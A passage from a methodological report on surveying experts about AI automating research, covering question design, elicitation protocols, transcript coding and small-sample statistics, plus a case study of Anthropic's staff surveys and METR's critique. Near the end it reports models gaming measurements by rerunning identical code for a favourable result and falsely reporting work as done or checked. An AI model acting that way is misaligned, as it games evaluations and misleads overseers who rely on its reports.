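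Each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several other reasons. What happens by 2030 may be weak evidence about 2100. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect a large rise, since even a 10% chance of going above 1% would contradict the starting forecast. The participants may also have missed the best questions. The two groups mostly found different questions most informative, so investigating what worried one group would often have done little to change the other's view.

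Shared expectations may also be part of the explanation. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. If opponents expect the same things by 2030, we shouldn't expect learning what happened to bring them together.

A five-year question about someone's own work is more promising, because the task and the forecast concern the same few years and the task is usually part of the job. One task could then account for much more than 5% of a disagreement, although nobody has measured this.

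### What goes wrong, and what to do about it

The most common problem is that the tasks are vague, and making them precise can introduce another problem. One of the institute's interviewees named the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The question writers asked instead whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. Anyone can check the answer, but it depends on Carlsmith's opinion. McCaslin and colleagues had their writers imagine cases in which the event happens but the answer to the question is "no", and cases in which it doesn't happen but the answer is "yes". An interviewer can do this with the respondent by asking, "Suppose an agent passes this test. How might you still think it couldn't do the real task?" If he thinks of a likely case, they change the wording, and he gives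 his numbers again.

AI sometimes does a task without changing anyone's work. An agent might find the cause of a surprising result but cost more than the researcher's time, or need so much supervision that he does the search himself anyway. He may have overlooked this when he named the task, so the interviewer can ask, "If AI could do this tomorrow, what would you stop doing next week?" If he wouldn't stop doing anything, the task's expected shift should be small. If he would stop only once he trusted the results, the interviewer can add that to the task's wording, for instance "and your group uses it for most such searches without repeating the work". The revised task is less likely to happen but more informative. Keeping the original task as well shows whether he is waiting for a new ability or for people to rely on it.

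The influence of tasks that the interviewer suggests is harder to spot in the results, because a polite respondent may agree that any impressive task would change his mind. Asking the open question first prevents some of this. McCaslin and colleagues also advise interviewers to leave silences unfilled and to avoid descriptions that the respondent hasn't used. "What would it have to do?" is better than "Would it have to write a whole paper?" The interviewer should record who first mentioned each task and report her suggestions separately from the respondent's. She can also add a task that should be irrelevant to the prepared list, such as writing better conference invitations. If a respondent says that this task would also raise his forecast by 20 points, he is probably just being agreeable.

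Respondents may also read a condition as evidence of something else. One of the institute's questions was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI that experts considered aligned. Superforecasters on average lowered their forecasts of extinction under this condition, even though it sounds like bad news. They may have reasoned that a world without aligned advanced AI would probably have no advanced AI at all. If so, they made no mistake, because a conditional forecast should include whatever the condition implies. The problem arises when respondents infer different things from the condition and the interviewer combines their answers as if they had imagined the same future, as happened with the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot.

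The remedy is to ask, "What else do you think would be true if this had happened?" If the colleague says that an agent able to do week-long searches could surely also choose experiments, the interviewer can ask him to suppose that it still chooses them badly. From the change in his answer, she can tell how much of the 50% came from the search itself. For two tasks that matter a lot, she can ask about all four combinations of success and failure. The institute did this with four events, which meant 16 combinations. Superforecasters said their forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Such questions are tiring, and answering them may change people's views. Between the main survey and this one, two of the seven who took part raised their unconditional forecasts about fourfold, perhaps because of the exercise or months of news.

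The last problem is that when AI does the task years later, the respondent may not change his forecast. Researchers are seldom quick to say they were wrong. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after running joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group objected to the question, and one said scientists' prior beliefs were irrelevant to science.

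The interviewer writes down the respondent's conditional forecasts, his reasons and the agreed test for the task, and sends him a copy so that he can be held to his answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts made before the results of a randomised trial. The trial, run by Active Site, tested whether language models helped novices do laboratory biology. Forecasters recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Their estimates converged noticeably once they saw results from mid-2025 and one another's forecasts. Because they received both together, the trial's results may not explain all of the convergence.

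When AI seems to have done the colleague's task, the interviewer should ask him whether it passed the agreed test before asking for a new forecast. Otherwise, if he doesn't want to change his forecast, he may decide that AI failed the test. If he agrees that AI passed but stays at 20%, he may still have a good reason. His company may have cut its computing budget, or AI may have managed the task only in November 2031, too late to change much by the end of December. His 50% was an average over every date on which AI might have succeeded, including much earlier ones.

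The interviewer can avoid the timing problem by also asking about an earlier date, such as December 2028. The researcher might give the task a 10% chance of being done by then and say that this would raise his forecast for 2031 to 70%. The expected shift is 10 points, compared with 18 for the later date, but he would learn the result three years before the forecast comes due.

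## Choosing whom to ask and summarising what they say

A researcher at a leading AI company and a professor of computer science may answer the same question differently because they see different things in their jobs. In a study with eight or even 25 respondents, inviting a few different people could change the result.

### What each group knows

Staff at leading AI companies use models that outsiders have not seen, and they know how much of their colleagues' work AI agents already do. But many own shares in their employer, and people who expect fast progress may be more likely to take such jobs. Academics have less financial stake in the answer and work on a wider range of problems, but they may judge AI by weaker models than company staff use.

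Managers know about hiring, budgets and how a company shares out its computing power, all of which affect whether a capable AI gets the work. They see less of the checking and debugging that fill a researcher's week, so a good demonstration may impress them too much. Some have also promised investors or staff that AI will do certain things by a certain date.

The best outside forecasters have good records on short-term questions, and their own jobs are not at stake. But they have to learn about the tasks second-hand, and they can have interests of their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, warns that people with a stake in AI companies might try to move prices on prediction markets. It adds that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist,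 and economists when it will change the economy. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

For a study of daily work, most respondents should be people who do the work, because only they can list its tasks and hours. A few managers and forecasters can then answer the same question about those task lists. The interviewer should report each group separately, because an overall average depends on the mix. If company researchers average 70% and academics 30%, a sample of seven company researchers and nine academics averages 47.5%. With the same opinions in each group, a sample of twelve company researchers and four academics averages 60%.

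### Whether researchers exempt their own jobs

AI Impacts (2022) asked AI researchers when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become fully automatable. Respondents expected their own job to be last, as they also did in the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents in 2023 had named as likely to be among the last to become fully automatable. Computing and mathematics received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56).

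One explanation is that people exempt their own jobs, perhaps because they don't want to imagine a machine replacing them, or because they know the difficulties of their own work in detail and a truck driver's only in outline. The other is that research really is harder to automate than driving or selling.

Respondents expected AI to master their own research sooner than other people's, the opposite of what we would expect if they were only protecting themselves. The combined forecast in 2023 gave even odds that AI could research and write a good machine-learning paper within 19 years. It gave the same odds for proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish within 22 years and solving a famous open problem within 27.

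A fixed reluctance to imagine being replaced also doesn't explain well why the forecasts changed so fast. Among respondents who named years, the average date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for surgeons moved 6 years, the date for salespeople 3.5, and the date for truck drivers hardly at all. The 22-year figure is rough (the 95% interval is 9 to 35), and a distant date has more room to move. But Grace and colleagues found that AI researcher was the only one of the four occupations whose date had moved earlier since 2016.

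Outsiders don't seem to think AI research is easier to automate, either. In METR's pilot survey, superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration of AI progress a lower probability than AI experts did, though the question was about the pace of progress, not whether anyone's job would be automated.

Respondents therefore seem to have believed that research of all kinds is hard to automate. In mathematics, at least, AI has progressed faster than they expected. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem by about 2050. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon described as arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry. A mathematician's job includes more than solving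 famous problems, but AI researchers can't have been protecting their own jobs when they predicted such a late date for mathematics.

One result still fits the first explanation. Respondents were most likely to skip the question about what year their own occupation would become automatable. About 90% of those who saw it answered, compared with 96% for the average question. Those who skipped it may have disliked the question or just found it difficult.

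An interviewer could test the two explanations by asking AI researchers and chemists about both jobs. Suppose the AI researchers give AI research a 40% chance of automation and chemistry 60%. If the chemists say 60% for AI research and 40% for chemistry, each group rates its own job as less likely to be automated. If the chemists give the same answers as the AI researchers, both groups think AI research is harder to automate.

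### Company researchers and academics in 2025

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers in 2025, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September. Seven of the 25 had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion". Eight had taken part in conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. Field and colleagues found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

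Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

Participants offered several reasons for the split. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss where it might lead. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Some participants also pointed out that believers leave universities for AI companies, and that those companies gain from exaggerating. Company researchers' forecasts deserve extra weight if they have seen more than academics have, but not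 if the split exists only because believers moved to the companies. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, but an interviewer could ask people who recently changed jobs what they had expected before they moved.

All three recruitment routes also favoured people who had already thought about AI improving itself. By contrast, the invitations to the 2023 AI Impacts survey described its subject only as the future of AI progress. Just 7.6% of its respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at every task.

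The method of classifying answers may have widened the split between company and university researchers. Field and colleagues gave the AI model Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and had it choose a category for the participant's position, with supporting quotations. Their published example prompt also included the participant's type of employer. If Claude associated companies with optimism, it could have classified an ambiguous answer as optimistic when it came from a company researcher and as sceptical when it came from a university researcher. It would have been safer to leave out the employer and have a person classify some of the transcripts independently.

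Participants had different kinds of AI in mind. Field and colleagues used a broad definition, AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, to avoid influencing anyone's answers. One person could be picturing a better coding assistant while another pictured a laboratory without people.

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers gave all five researchers they interviewed the same scenario, in which every employee had 30 fast AI copies. Each researcher first recalled a project of their own that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster the copies would have finished it. They then estimated how much sooner three, ten or thirty years of ordinary progress would arrive. Starting from a real project is worth copying because it lets respondents reason from something they remember.

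A fixed scenario makes answers about the effects of automation easier to compare, but those answers aren't evidence of whether or when automation will happen, because respondents have to assume that it already has. One of the five respondents objected that real AI systems would be much better than people at some things and worse at others. All five came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

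### Mathematicians before and after a difficult summer

The timing of interviews also matters when AI is improving quickly. In July 2026, a journalist writing for Understanding AI talked to more than 20 mathematicians at their field's main congress in Philadelphia. Many were optimistic about their own work and seemed to expect AI to keep complementing people. A minority were already pessimistic. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to overtake professional mathematicians "very shortly".

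Three months later, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reported much gloomier answers from 268 mathematicians at almost 60 institutions in at least five countries. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. The survey included multiple-choice and open questions.

On the main career question, about 70% of respondents said their odds of continuing in mathematics had fallen since mid-July and 9% said they had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, an Indian news report, adds that about 76% thought AI would make a permanent university post harder to get, and that a similar share said it had weakened their desire to work on hard problems. It also reports that about 59% doubted mathematics would still be an interesting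 and meaningful career for them in ten years.

These answers don't show how much of a mathematician's work AI will do. A student whose odds of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose odds fell from 90% to 10%. Either student's odds might have fallen because AI can do the work, because universities are hiring less, or because the work has stopped being fun.

Brandenberger and her co-authors published the survey in late October, but the form had closed just after 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to mathematical problems, according to VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*. Respondents therefore had little time to absorb that news, though a reader who knew only the publication date would assume they had weeks. Brandenberger and her co-authors say the survey reflects a short period.

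The difference between July and October may reflect who was asked rather than a change of mind. The July group included professors with secure jobs, while the autumn group were near the start of their careers and had chosen to fill in a form about AI. Measuring a change of mind would require asking the same people twice. An interviewer should therefore publish the date of each interview and the AI systems the respondent was using at the time.

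### Borrowing from established procedures

Many people who run formal elicitations use one of three procedures, and interviewers can borrow parts of each.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) has two rounds. For a probability, each expert first privately gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best estimate. Asking for both extremes first makes people think of reasons on each side. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's figures without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. In the second round, each expert privately gives a new estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

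SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, suits an uncertain quantity, such as the share of today's working hours that AI will take over by 2031. The experts review the evidence, and each privately gives a middle value and a range. The facilitator plots the answers as curves, and the group discusses them. The experts then try to agree on one curve that could reasonably represent the view of an impartial observer who had heard the discussion. This gives a decision-maker a single answer, but it can hide disagreement or give a forceful speaker too much influence. Publishing the private curves as well makes disagreement easier to see.

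Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The person running the study knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. About 90% of the true answers should fall between the low and high values. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true answer about that often, and among those experts, the ones with narrower ranges get more.

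Abigail Colson and Cooke compared these weights with a simple average in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights using some of the test questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. This is good evidence that the weights help with questions that resemble the test questions. For automation, the test questions might be about next month's benchmark scores, and someone who predicts those well may know little about 2031. Ten such questions would also take up much of an interview. With eight respondents, it makes more sense to weight everyone equally.

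All three procedures have experts answer privately first. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When the students could see other people's estimates, their answers became more alike but not collectively more accurate. Someone reading such a group's final answers might mistake the agreement for knowledge.

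Discussion can help when people exchange reasons as well as numbers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this on 5,180 people in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). Participants answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of answers people gave alone. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so neither shows how discussion affects five-year forecasts.

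Interviewing researchers one at a time keeps their answers private. After the last interview, the interviewer can send everyone the anonymous forecasts with the main reasons for each, and ask whether they want to change their own. She should publish both rounds, because the first shows how much people disagreed before they heard from one another.

### Turning transcripts into findings

Analysts usually use thematic coding to summarise the reasons people give. They read the transcripts and attach a short label, called a code, to each passage that expresses a particular idea, such as "checking takes too long". They then define each code, reread all the transcripts using the definitions, and group related codes into themes.

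In 22 of the 25 interview transcripts from Field and colleagues, participants discuss milestones or evidence that would change their view. Coding ability came up eight times, and one professor wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Demonstrations that AI can do research by itself came up in five transcripts. One participant suggested having AI train a model with 7 billion parameters almost without human help.

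The other participants may also have thought coding ability important. In a semi-structured interview, someone may leave out a milestone only because another subject took up the time. To find out how many people agree with an idea, the interviewer has to ask all of them about it. She should then report how many raised the idea themselves and, separately, how many agreed when asked.

How researchers count mixed answers can also change a finding. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected advanced research models to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. In their detailed results, 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would keep such models internal. Ten thought they would, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. A reader could therefore put the share at 68% (17 of 25), 50% (10 of 20)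 or 40% (10 of 25). The 17 probably includes most of the mixed answers, but a table with every category would have avoided the problem.

The first author developed the codes alone, so nobody can tell whether a second person would have applied them in the same way. To check this, two people can classify the same transcripts separately. Suppose that they sort 25 transcripts into "clear path" and "major obstacles", and agree on 20. That is 80%, but some agreement would happen by luck. If each of them chooses "clear path" for 60% of the transcripts, two people choosing at random would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

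(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 0 means the two coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. At 0.58, they should look at the five transcripts they disagreed about, make the definitions more precise and try again on new transcripts. The same check works when one of the coders is an AI model.

### Reporting eight answers

With eight respondents, the interviewer can print every forecast. Suppose they are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 25%, but nobody gave either figure. The full list shows that six people think automation is less likely than not and two think it is likely. A small table can also include each person's main reason and type of employer, provided that these details don't identify anyone.

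It would be misleading to report that 25% of AI researchers expect automation because two of the eight do. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true share could be very different. A Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error, shows how different. For a share *p* of *n* people, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

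where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 8, this is about (0.49 ± 0.38)/1.48, or 7% to 59%. The usual formula would give −5% to 55%, and a negative share is impossible. If none of the eight had expected automation, the Wilson interval would still reach 32%.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing a random sample, and no study of this kind has drawn one. Owen found some of his eight participants through existing contacts, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to its survey of technical workers. Non-response could greatly change a result. In the study by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 participants put the automation of AI research among the worst risks from AI. The share among all 182 people invited would be 11% if the other 157 all disagreed and 97% if they all agreed.

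Limits that wide are no use as an estimate, but the interviewer can look up the people who didn't respond. Grace and colleagues gathered public information on 369 respondents to their survey and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry had responded at only 61% of the overall rate, and those with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Reassuringly, most such characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts, although a public profile can't show whether sceptics were more likely to ignore the email. In a pilot, Grace and colleagues also found that offering $50 substantially raised the response rate.

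In a smaller study, the interviewer can email the five-year question to people who decline an interview, since it takes a minute to answer. She should email all of them, and put any later questions to all respondents, because following up only surprising answers can bias the result. She should then report how many people she invited, how many took part, how many answered each question, and what the people who declined said.

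## Staff surveys used to judge a model's risk

In February 2026, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff as evidence that the model could not. METR later reviewed the survey and found faults that are easy to repeat in similar studies.

The question was a short-range version of the five-year one. Staff judged whether an existing model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, Anthropic's grade for entry-level researchers, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model instructions, memory and access to other programs. Better scaffolding can make the same model much more capable, so a company that considers only today's tools may underestimate what it is releasing.

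### Why the answer mattered

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, set a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

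Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold. It chose tasks that an entry-level researcher should manage, so a model that failed them could not replace one. Passing proves much less, because the job involves more than those tasks. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the tests that they no longer helped to show it was below the threshold. In one test, it used experimental scaffolding to make a piece of code run 427 times as fast, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic had equated with 40 hours of expert work. With ordinary scaffolding, the speedup was less than half as large.

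The survey therefore became the main evidence, but its result mattered less because Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made that promise partly so that its precautions would not depend on such a subjective judgement. But Anthropic also used the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to support a much broader claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was "very low".

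### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Eleven of the 16 respondents thought the model was unlikely to become a replacement within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job with existing tools.

Some of these last five had also given inconsistent answers, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that it hardly improved their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

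Staff comments were more mixed than the "0 of 16" result. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and said it sometimes finished a week's task in less than a day with some help. They also said it lacked taste, struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" and thought it very likely that near-future models could cross the threshold.

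Anthropic had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would matter. It said only that it would expect many of them, across most or all areas of its research, for a model above the threshold. In 2025, its rule had been that a model was below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate a junior researcher's work and their median productivity gain was below threefold. For Opus 4.6, five of 16 participants (31%) originally answered "yes" and the median gain was twofold, so the model would have been below the threshold under the old rule. The comparison is loose, because the 2025 question didn't allow for three months of improvements. Still, Anthropic could have defended the same decision with the original answers.

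### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but finds that the company's evidence was not enough to show this. METR rated each problem it found as minor or significant.

It rated the answer options as a significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who considered replacement almost impossible had to choose the same option as someone who gave it a 45% chance. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model would qualify. A company has to be able to distinguish a 40% chance from a 1% chance if it wants to call a risk very low.

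METR also thought the survey's presentation might have suggested an answer, though it rated this as a minor problem. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff were told at the start that their answers were a main input for ruling ASL-4, a level of safeguards, in or out. METR did not object to telling staff what the survey was for. However, the crucial question was in a table labelled as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could have read this as the company's forecast and been anchored by it.

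The follow-up conversations were another minor problem. Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, and staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

Even without pressure, questioning only the people who gave one of the answers can bias the result. Suppose 12 of 16 people believe replacement is unlikely and four believe it is likely. Two of the 12 misread the question and choose "likely", and one of the four misreads it and chooses "unlikely", so the form shows five "likely" answers. If the company questions only those five people, it corrects two mistakes and reports that three people think replacement is likely. If it questions everyone, it also corrects the third mistake and reports the right number, four.

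One of the five real respondents never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a "no". METR rated this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. It wrote that an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

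METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all said "no", the Wilson interval for the share of "yes" answers would extend up to 19%.

METR had other significant objections that better wording would not have fixed. Its own trials had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work, and it was especially sceptical of their guesses about how much better tooling could improve a model they had barely used. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing for this. METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but wanted evidence.

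The objection most relevant to choosing a survey question is that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. METR described a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Everyone there could truthfully answer that AI can't replace a researcher, and progress could still become much faster.

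### Why METR agreed, and what Anthropic changed

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and some analysis of how staff used it. METR (2026) wrote in its summary of the original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the Risk Report alone.

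For future surveys, METR recommended offering an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents give any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Outside the surveys, it suggested that Anthropic track how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of its research.

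Anthropic's known response was limited. METR sent the company two versions of the review on 27 April, one of which assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections to the Risk Report. The corrected report would make clear that one person had never directly answered, and would describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", a word the survey had used but the report had left out. Both versions kept the criticisms of the answer options, the framing and the respondents' calibration. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it did not do so, and it removed nothing.

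### The surveys before and after

Anthropic had been asking staff about replacement since at least May 2025, and it changed the question, the sample and the follow-up as it went:

| Model | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | None thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | None thought so |
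| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none thought it had crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | Five did not choose "unlikely" at first; Anthropic reported none after follow-up |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | One thought it was already a replacement; four gave it a 50% chance within three months |
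| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | – | No replacement survey reported |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes the first of these surveys. Each participant spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and estimated their productivity gain. Participants were then asked directly whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. The question included no date or probability, but they had at least examined the model with that question in mind. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers a similar survey.

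Anthropic recruited most of its Opus 4.5 survey respondents from the 30 staff who used its coding tool most, but for Opus 4.6 it deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. It explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Both concerns are reasonable, but the change makes the surveys hard to compare. The average reported productivity gain fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, presumably because the respondents differed, since the newer model was generally more capable.

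The survey on Claude Mythos Preview was clearly better in one respect, because Anthropic held no follow-up conversations and published the answers as people had given them. But it added that the numbers would probably have fallen if it had talked to respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6. The earlier drop is weak evidence for this guess, because Anthropic had questioned only one side. The card's short account gives neither the survey's wording nor its answer options. METR had sent Anthropic its list of criticisms on 25 March, so the company may have designed the Mythos survey before it saw them.

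By then Anthropic had rewritten its policy, and the survey question no longer matched it. The new threshold required AI that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically sped up progress, for example by doubling the pace. This partly addresses METR's objection about research speeding up without full automation. But staff were still judging whether the model could replace one new hire, which a model could do while falling well short of the new threshold.

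Anthropic read the Mythos answers as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being such a replacement, and he thought they didn't. He was right that five such answers out of 18 fit either possibility, so Anthropic needed other evidence to choose between them.

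Anthropic's main evidence came from everyday use of Mythos Preview. It published examples of the model making mistakes that a good researcher would avoid. In one, the model finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. The decision was a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

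The company also asked staff how much more productive Mythos made them, and their answer, about four times, drew criticism too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* dismisses the survey as "mostly capturing vibes", with no clear link to any particular measure of productivity. It calls on Anthropic to publish its method for converting such answers into a pace of AI progress, or to let outsiders review it privately.

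For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on daily use, measures of its own acceleration and a sample of 886 everyday uses of the model. In 41 of these, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. This evidence is more concrete than an opinion about replacement, and readers can judge the published examples. But the counts don't measure how often a new hire makes the same mistakes, or how many of the model's mistakes better tooling would prevent.

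Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the company's Risk Report of August 2026, gives scores from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and an internal model called Model 2 62.8%. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company saw signs that automated research was accelerating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. These judgements still draw partly on staff opinion, because the company's internal measures of acceleration include people's estimates of their own productivity.

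### Other staff surveys, and whether other companies run them

In August 2025, Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for general research and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check.

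Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, has two features that would matter more in a survey about risk. Some answer options are 20 percentage points wide, so a person who never used AI and a person who used it for nearly a day a week would choose the same option. The form also starts by asking for the respondent's name, which could make people reluctant to give an answer their employer might not like.

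There is little public sign that other AI companies survey their staff about replacement, though they may do so without publishing the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that publish test results, but only Anthropic as an example of a company that surveys staff on whether a model could automate a junior researcher. METR also names only Anthropic when it compares its own survey of technical workers with earlier ones.

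Chan, Padarath and colleagues want AI companies to survey staff regularly, which they consider easy. The surveys would ask about each kind of task separately, including how much faster AI makes it and how many hours a week it saves. They would also ask how people's daily tasks have changed, and how much AI tools will speed up AI progress over the next six months. A company could then see whether AI helps the people who build models more than the people who make them safe.

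Their replacement question is "To what extent could AI tools replace a newly hired junior researcher?" The question isn't leading, but it has no date or probability, so nobody could score the answers. They also warn that such a survey can miss tasks AI has already taken over.

They propose a separate survey for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. When staff approve a decision, they would record whether AI suggested the options, drafted the memo or raised a concern that changed the outcome, how crucial its part was, and how people had overseen it. An advantage is that staff would describe something that has just happened instead of judging what a model might be able to do. But they may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and companies may not want to reveal how they make such decisions.

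### A neutral version of the question

A company in Anthropic's position in early February 2026 could have asked:

> Think of the work a newly hired entry-level researcher would do on your team over three months. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 got this work instead, with the same information and access. (a) What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the model could do all of it with the tools your team has today? (b) What is the probability that the model could do all of it with the tools your team would have on 30 April 2026, if two engineers worked until then on improving them? Assume the model itself does not change. Count the model as able to do the work only if the results would be as good as the new hire's and would take your team no more time to supervise. You may use fractions of a percent. Please describe the work you had in mind and give your main reason.

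The biggest change is that people can give any percentage, as METR recommended. The company can then see whether someone who says "unlikely" means 1% or 40%, and because there are 16 respondents, it can publish every answer.

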